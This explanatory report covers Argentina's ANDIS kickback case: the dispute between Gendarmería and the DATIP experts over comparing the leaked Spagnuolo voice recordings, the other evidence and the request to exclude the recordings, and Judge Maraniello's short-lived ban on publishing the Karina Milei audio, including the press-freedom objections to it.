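The five DATIP experts signed in dissent. Política Argentina's *Caso ANDIS* (2026) gives the fullest account of their objections. They argued that Gendarmería could have compared the voices, because the protocol required at least two of the three methods. In the perceptual method, a trained listener compares features such as accent and rhythm. In the semi-automatic method, an analyst selects sounds and measures them with software. In the automatic method, a program scores the recordings as a whole. The calibration problem concerned the automatic method.

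Gendarmería's stated reason was that listening alone was not enough, which is consistent with DATIP's own two-method rule. But DATIP proposed combining listening with semi-automatic measurement, so the objection does not apply to its proposal. Re-recording distorts the measurements too, so the comparison might still have produced only a weak result. Even so, a likelihood ratio of 5 or 10, with its limits clearly stated, would have given the judge more information than no comparison did.

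DATIP also objected that Gendarmería had made contradictory decisions. On 2 September Gendarmería judged one of the files suitable and took steps to obtain a sample of Spagnuolo's voice, but two weeks later it dropped the comparison. Gendarmería may have recognized the signs of re-recording only after the first decision, which would be a legitimate reason to reconsider.

DATIP also thought the laboratory should have run other available measurements to test for AI, and that one laboratory's limitations did not make the task technically impossible. It wanted an analysis of whether the cuts had removed other speakers, picked out fragments or joined passages to change what someone appeared to be saying. On chain of custody, it argued that a drive handed in voluntarily could not have the same documented history as one that police had seized in a raid. It could trace this drive back to the prosecutor's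 office and had found no sign of later tampering. The DATIP experts said Gendarmería did not let them include these objections in the report's conclusions, so they had to put them in a separate annex.

El Destape overstated the dissent. Mizrahi wrote that, for DATIP, it was possible to determine that the recordings were true. The objections he lists are weaker: comparison was possible, there were reasons to think the voice was human, nobody had found a concrete sign of artificial manipulation, and the experts should have studied the edits more closely. DATIP had not compared the voices either, so it had no result that could identify Spagnuolo. Mizrahi's headline was more careful and referred to the possibility of checking whether the recordings were Spagnuolo's.

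Gendarmería's experts work under the executive. DATIP's experts work for the prosecution service, and the prosecutor in the case called them in. These ties are relevant to weighing the findings, but they do not prove that anyone slanted the work. An outside laboratory could test DATIP's main claim by trying the comparison itself. M24Digital reported that the prosecution was considering a request to repeat that part of the examination.

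### Evidence outside the recordings

Some of the best evidence about the voice comes from two witnesses rather than from acoustic analysis. Fernando Cerimedo, a political consultant who worked on Javier Milei's 2023 campaign, and Agustín Rodríguez both told prosecutors that Spagnuolo had described a kickback scheme. If they are telling the truth, Spagnuolo was saying in private much the same thing as the voice in the recordings, which makes it more likely that the voice is his.

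Their testimony is weaker evidence that the kickbacks took place, because both men were repeating what they said Spagnuolo had told them and so were not independent witnesses to a payment. They also testified after Carnaval published the clips, so news coverage could have influenced their memories or accounts.

A third witness, the Bolivian lawyer Nadia Beller, might help establish where the recordings came from. Beller, who had already testified once, said she had information about the leak. Lijo ordered a second hearing by video link, and Bolivian prosecutors proposed holding it on 23 September. A witness who could identify who made the recordings, or produce the original device, could do more to settle the dispute than another analysis of the re-recorded files.

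The phones, contracts and purchase records are mainly evidence about whether there was corruption at ANDIS. They could also support the recordings if the speaker mentions details that were not public in August 2025 and later turned up in seized documents. Such matches would suggest that the speaker, or whoever wrote a fake script, had inside knowledge, but they would not show that the speaker was Spagnuolo. Evidence of rigged purchasing also does not show that Karina Milei received 3 percent.

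Picardi does not rely on the recordings as proof, and according to Diario Panorama he also maintains that his evidence predates their publication. A contract signed in 2024 does predate it, and what the contract proves does not depend on the recordings. But investigators may have found it only because the recordings prompted them to look. The defense relies on that link when it argues that an illegal recording would invalidate the whole case.

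### The request to exclude the recordings

On 17 November, five days after Gendarmería filed its report, Perfil reported that Spagnuolo's lawyers had asked the court to exclude the recordings. Sources in Picardi's office replied that the recordings "have no importance." Página 12 called Gendarmería's report a "favor" to Spagnuolo in its headline. The report helped him in one respect, since a positive match would have made it harder to argue for excluding the recordings.

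Lijo had not ruled when the newspapers reported the request. A court can exclude recordings because nobody can verify their origin or integrity, so excluding these would not mean the court had found them fake. If Picardi is right about his other evidence, the indictments would survive without the recordings. M24Digital reported that the defense also wants to challenge the first raids of August 2025 and strengthen a possible request to dismiss the charges. The challenge to the raids is a greater threat to the prosecution, because a ruling against them could also exclude evidence that police seized there.

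## The court ban on publication and the press-freedom objections

On 1 September 2025, three days after Carnaval published the Karina Milei recordings, Judge Alejandro Patricio Maraniello banned the media from circulating them. He runs a federal civil and commercial court in Buenos Aires and had no role in the corruption case. Karina Milei had asked for the ban through Santiago Viola, a lawyer who also represented her brother's party.

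The deputies Paulón and Fein (2025) quoted the order's operative words in *Proyecto de resolución*, which asked Congress to condemn it. Maraniello ordered "only" that circulation stop, and "solely" for recordings made in the Casa Rosada, announced on 29 August and attributed to Karina Milei. The ban applied to written and audiovisual media, social networks and any website, platform or web channel, and he instructed ENACOM, the national communications regulator, to notify them all. The ban did not cover the Spagnuolo recordings because, as El Cronista explained, they were allegedly made in a public place.

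Press accounts agree that Maraniello granted only part of the request, but they do not specify what he refused. The words "only" and "solely" suggest that Karina Milei had asked for more. In a separate criminal complaint, the Security Ministry sought a broader ban on any written or audiovisual material from what it called an illegal operation, which would have covered recordings of other officials too. El Cronista treated Maraniello's order as the answer to that complaint, but the two cases were before different judges.

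*Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University newsletter 26 September 2025* (2025) summarizes Maraniello's reasoning. He accepted that the constitution and human rights treaties prohibit prior censorship "save in absolutely exceptional circumstances," in the newsletter's words. He then applied the usual test for a preliminary injunction, an order that protects a claimant until a court decides the main lawsuit. The test requires that the claimant probably be in the right and that waiting be dangerous. He concluded that publishing the recordings, whose contents nobody had verified, could harm Karina Milei's privacy and honor and the security of the state's institutions, and that a court could not easily repair the harm later.

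### A privacy claim and a claim of fabrication

AI played no reported part in this reasoning and is not mentioned in the order's operative words, Columbia's summary or the ruling that lifted the ban, Juzgado Civil y Comercial Federal 5's *Milei, Karina Elizabeth s/medidas cautelares* (2025). Maraniello did not decide whether the voice was Karina Milei's, and referred to recordings "attributed" to her.

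As with the Spagnuolo recordings, a complaint about secret taping is hard to reconcile with a claim that AI generated the speech. If the clips had proved synthetic, Karina Milei's privacy and security arguments would have failed, since both depended on someone having taped her in the palace. Her honor argument could have survived, because fake speech in a person's voice can damage her reputation. Read literally, the ban covered only recordings "made in the Casa Rosada," so it would not have applied to a wholly synthetic clip.

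Karina Milei's lawyer could have pleaded privacy in case the recordings were real and honor in case they were fake. Her side instead presented them as real speech that someone had tampered with, and an edited recording can still invade a person's privacy. The Buenos Aires Times' *Court blocks further publication of Karina Milei audio recordings* (2025) reports that the spokesman, Manuel Adorni, wrote that someone had recorded private conversations and then "manipulated" them.

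### The criminal complaint

The Security Ministry's complaint went to a federal criminal court where Julián Ercolini was the acting judge. It alleged an illegal intelligence operation to misinform the public and destabilize the election. El Cronista reported that it named four people: Mauro Federico, who had presented the recordings on Carnaval; Jorge Rial, a panelist there who had claimed that videos existed too; Pablo Toviggino, a businessman whom the ministry described as the channel's owner and financier; and Franco Bindi, a lawyer and the partner of Marcela Pagano, a deputy who had broken with Milei's party.

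The ministry asked the court for searches of all four homes, and for searches and a forensic seizure at Carnaval's offices and studios. It also asked for the company registry's records of the channel's ultimate owners. These requests mattered more to the journalists than the ban on publishing one set of recordings, because a seized phone can reveal all of a journalist's sources.

Security Minister Patricia Bullrich blamed "parallel national" and "foreign" intelligence services. In a radio interview on 1 September, she recalled an earlier complaint about people linked to former Russian intelligence services and added that Venezuela "could have an influence." In these quoted remarks, Bullrich voiced suspicions but gave no evidence connecting either country to the tapes. Russia denied involvement, according to Particle News' *Judge blocks publication of palace audio tied to Karina Milei*. El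 Cronista's *La Justicia abrió la investigación con reparos* (2025) reported that the government assumed it had been betrayed from within and that some officials privately suspected deputies who had recently left the party. Pagano accused the cabinet chief, Guillermo Francos, and one of his subordinates of being behind the leak.

The prosecutor Carlos Stornelli opened an investigation on 2 September but refused to "dig into" any journalist's sources. He noted that this protection covered journalists' homes unless a judge gave reasons for a search. He also left open whether anyone had committed a crime. *Argentina*, a country report by the Inter American Press Association (IAPA), a Miami-based organization representing more than 1,300 publications, mentions a request for searches but does not mention any being carried out. The investigation continued after the ban ended, and Spagnuolo later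 testified in it that someone had spied on him.

### The argument against the ban

Article 14 of the Argentine constitution guarantees the right to publish ideas in the press without prior censorship, and article 32 forbids Congress to restrict press freedom by law. The legal guide that Amnistía Internacional published in Argentina defines prior censorship as any official order that forbids publication in advance, including orders by judges who are trying to protect somebody's honor or privacy. Under that definition, Maraniello's ban can count as prior censorship even though he is a judge, not a censor or a legislator.

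The American Convention on Human Rights, which has constitutional rank in Argentina, is more explicit. Its article 13 prohibits prior censorship and allows only legal liability after publication. The only exception lets the state restrict access to public entertainments to protect children. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention, ruled against Chile for banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*.

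Maraniello's allowance for "absolutely exceptional circumstances" is therefore looser than the convention's text. It resembles United States law, which in principle lets a government stop a publication if it meets a very heavy burden of justification. The Nixon administration failed to meet that burden in 1971, when it tried to stop The New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

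Amnistía Internacional also argues that the public had an interest in the recordings, since they involved a powerful official and the seat of government during a bribery scandal. Officials must accept more scrutiny than private citizens. *Amicus Curiae en el proceso CFP 002644/2025/1 Incidente Nº 1* (Palacios Ramírez, Zara and colleagues, 2026), a brief for a different case, sets out the Inter-American Court's reasons for this. Officials have chosen a public role, their work affects everyone, and they can easily respond publicly to criticism.

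The claim of public interest is the weakest part of the press-freedom argument on the facts. The published clips were about party unity and long working hours, and any public interest in the remaining material was a guess. But the argument doesn't depend on this claim, because under article 13 a court can't ban even purely private material in advance. Public interest affects only what happens after publication.

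The critics' last point is that Maraniello had not heard the recordings, so he could not know whether they contained a state secret, a family quarrel or evidence of a crime. A judge deciding an urgent request often has only one side's account, and Federico was very unlikely to hand over the recordings. But the order is hard to defend on this point even by Maraniello's own standard, because a judge who allows bans only in exceptional circumstances needs some evidence that those circumstances exist.

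Amnistía Internacional also found procedural faults. The order had no expiry date, was not tied to a main lawsuit, and named no defendant. The organization considered an order against everyone closer to a law than to a judgment. Journalists could not tell which recordings it covered. ENACOM was an odd choice to notify streaming channels and social networks, because it answers to the executive and has no authority over them.

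Carnaval had already broadcast two clips, and for those the order was an attempt to stop further circulation. It was prior censorship in the plainest sense only for the rest of the roughly 50 minutes of audio that Federico said he had.

### The government's case

Secret taping in a presidential palace is serious whatever the tape contains, because someone who can record the president's sister may also be able to record a discussion of defense or foreign policy. Adorni called the taping a violation of "institutional privacy" and denied that freedom of expression was at stake. An unnamed official told El Cronista that the government wanted to find out who was recording, not to hide what the recordings contained.

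The timing was also suspicious, since the order came six days before the Buenos Aires provincial election (*Argentine judge bans release of Karina Milei audios amid scandal*, Buenos Aires Times, 2025). According to El Cronista, the remaining recordings were apparently going to be released in installments during the campaign. That might have left the person on the tapes no time to supply the context before people voted.

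Liability after publication addresses some of these concerns better than others. The taping itself called for a criminal investigation, which the government already had. Banning a broadcast does not identify who made the tape or remove a hidden microphone.

Suing after publication is a real but imperfect remedy for a breach of privacy, because damages cannot make people forget what they heard. An official taped discussing party business at work loses less than someone whose medical records leak, and she may also win no damages if she sues. The leading case concerned a civil judgment against the journalists Jorge Fontevecchia and Héctor D'Amico over articles about President Carlos Menem's private life. The Inter-American Court found in 2011 that Argentina had violated the journalists' freedom of expression.

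Honor claims face a further obstacle because, when a report on a public matter harms an official's reputation, Argentine courts require the official to prove that it was false and that the publisher knew it was or recklessly disregarded the truth. A journalist who airs a convincing voice clone after checking it with reasonable care would probably owe no damages. The victim would have to rely on a correction, which may not reach everyone who heard the fake.

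Punishing a publisher after publication works least well in national security cases, because it cannot make a military secret secret again. An absolute rule against prior censorship leaves that risk in place. The critics would have had a much harder case to answer if Karina Milei had shown the judge that the tapes contained such a secret, but no account of the order mentions one.

Holding publishers liable after publication is also slow, and a court will not rerun an election because a recording misled voters. But a ban can do equally irreversible harm, because voters who first hear a genuine and relevant recording after election day can no longer use it to decide their vote. The government could at least respond to the recordings at once, and Adorni and the president both did so on social media.

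### Who objected

Most of the objections concerned prior censorship. José Roberto Dutriz, IAPA's president, said that both the constitution and the American Convention prohibited the order, and that extending it to social media would encourage people to censor themselves. In IAPA's *Court Ban on Disseminating Audio Recordings Sets Negative Precedent* (2025), his colleague Martha Ramos argued that authorities who doubted the recordings' authenticity should investigate their origin or assign responsibility afterward. Her argument would apply equally to a suspected deepfake.

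The Argentine publishers' association ADEPA and the journalists' forum FOPEA insisted that journalists may face civil or criminal liability after they publish, but never restrictions beforehand. The Buenos Aires press union, SIPREBA, was more worried about protecting sources, according to MercoPress (2025). The human rights group CELS accused the government of criminalizing the people who spread the recordings instead of clarifying the facts. FOPEA recorded 278 attacks on the press in 2025, 55 percent more than the year before, according to CPJ's *Argentinian journalism stifled by President Milei’s public attacks, government repression* (2026).

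The former judge Oscar Venica called the order a clear case of censorship in La Voz de San Justo's *Jurista sobre el fallo que prohíbe audios de Karina Milei* (2025). He warned that accepting such measures meant knowingly giving up press freedom. Andrés Gil Domínguez challenged the order in court. This is consistent with his earlier petition against election deepfakes if a court needs proof before it restricts material. A court can examine a published deepfake before ordering its removal, but Maraniello had not examined anything when he issued the order.

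In Congress, Paulón and Fein cited rulings by the Supreme Court and the Inter-American Court against general restrictions on publication. They also wanted the Chamber's freedom of expression committee to start working properly. Its chair, a member of Milei's party, had left it inactive, and El Cronista reported that members convened it themselves after the ban. Roberto Sánchez objected in his *Proyecto de resolución* (2025) that the order was incompatible with the country's human rights treaties. Another *Proyecto de resolución* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025) rejected both the criminal complaint and the ban, and urged the courts to annul any measure restricting journalism.

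Another draft, filed with the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación (2025), objected that the proposed searches would violate the protection of journalists' sources and working files. It also criticized Maraniello for banning recordings whose content he did not know. But it overstated the order's reach by describing it as a ban on both the Karina Milei and the Spagnuolo recordings.

### Fifteen days of the ban

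The day after the order, a Uruguayan outlet called Dopamina published a new clip of a voice attributed to Karina Milei, saying that she respects Martín Menem, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, "as the head." El Destape published a clip with the same phrase in Argentina. Bullrich said that someone had taped it in Menem's offices in Congress and that she would widen the criminal complaint.

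If she was right about the location, El Destape had not broken the ban, which covered only recordings made in the Casa Rosada. To judge whether publishing a secret tape was legal, an editor had to know where it was recorded, and perhaps only the person who made it could say. Dopamina faced less legal risk because an Argentine judge has no direct power over a newsroom in Uruguay, but Argentines could still hear its clip online.

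Those who soon challenged the order included Gil Domínguez, Amnesty's Argentine association, CELS, SIPREBA, Federico and Fontevecchia, who runs the Perfil publishing group. On 15 September Karina Milei withdrew her legal action. The Buenos Aires Times' *Karina Milei drops legal action against audio recordings going public* (2025) and La Voz de San Justo's *Por qué Karina Milei desistió de reclamar* (2025) both cited court sources who said that she was responding to an appeal by the anticorruption NGO Poder Ciudadano. In his ruling, however, Maraniello identified Fontevecchia's motion as the one she was answering and did not mention Poder Ciudadano.

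Her brief denied that she had wanted prior censorship or had anything incriminating to hide. She claimed that the recordings "are being manipulated and edited" to create an operation against her and her family, and that press freedom could not protect the use of illegal tapes. She also argued that the civil case might interfere with the criminal investigation and that foreign media had already reproduced the recordings.

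She also told the judge that, at least on the information then available, the content did not affect her security, other people's rights or national security. That removed one of the main grounds for the ban. It also supports the critics' view that a judge should have found out what the tapes contained before banning their publication. It does not prove that her original fear was insincere, because she may not have known in August how much was on them.

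Maraniello lifted the ban on 16 September. He added that it would have lapsed anyway because Karina Milei had missed the legal deadline for filing a main lawsuit, as Gil Domínguez had pointed out. Since there was no longer a ban to overturn, he declared the appeals moot. The ban ended, as its critics wanted, but no higher court ruled that it had been unconstitutional.

Some suspected that the withdrawal was meant to avoid such a ruling. Roberto Gargarella, a constitutional scholar on Fontevecchia's legal team, was skeptical. In *Global Freedom of Expression Columbia University newsletter 23 October 2025* (2025), he attributed the withdrawal to the "improvisation, apathy, and clumsiness" of the government's lawyers. The lack of a lawsuit fits his explanation, but a claimant who only wanted to get past election day would not have needed to file one either.

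### Proceedings against the judge

Maraniello faced at least eight complaints when he issued the order, five of them for alleged sexual harassment, according to La Voz de San Justo's *El juez que prohibió publicar los audios de Karina Milei*. The Buenos Aires Times (2025) quoted unnamed judicial sources who said the government had looked for a judge "desperate enough to sign something like this." The accusation came from colleagues who disliked him, and they offered no proof that he had made a deal with the government.

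The complaints are before the Council of the Magistracy (Consejo de la Magistratura), which selects federal judges and investigates misconduct. A May 2026 agenda (Consejo de la Magistratura, 2026) includes a proposal by Senator Luis Juez to summon Maraniello. By August, Juez was proposing that the Council open removal proceedings against Maraniello and suspend him, but the agenda marks the item as postponed. The proposal combines several files, and the agenda entries do not list the ban as a ground for removal.

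El Litoral's *Cómo funciona el proceso para la destitución de jueces en la Nación* (2026) lists the four judges removed between 2022 and the end of October 2026, and Maraniello is not among them. It also lists the council's members, including the government's representative, Santiago Viola, who is now deputy justice minister and was Karina Milei's lawyer when she asked Maraniello for the ban.
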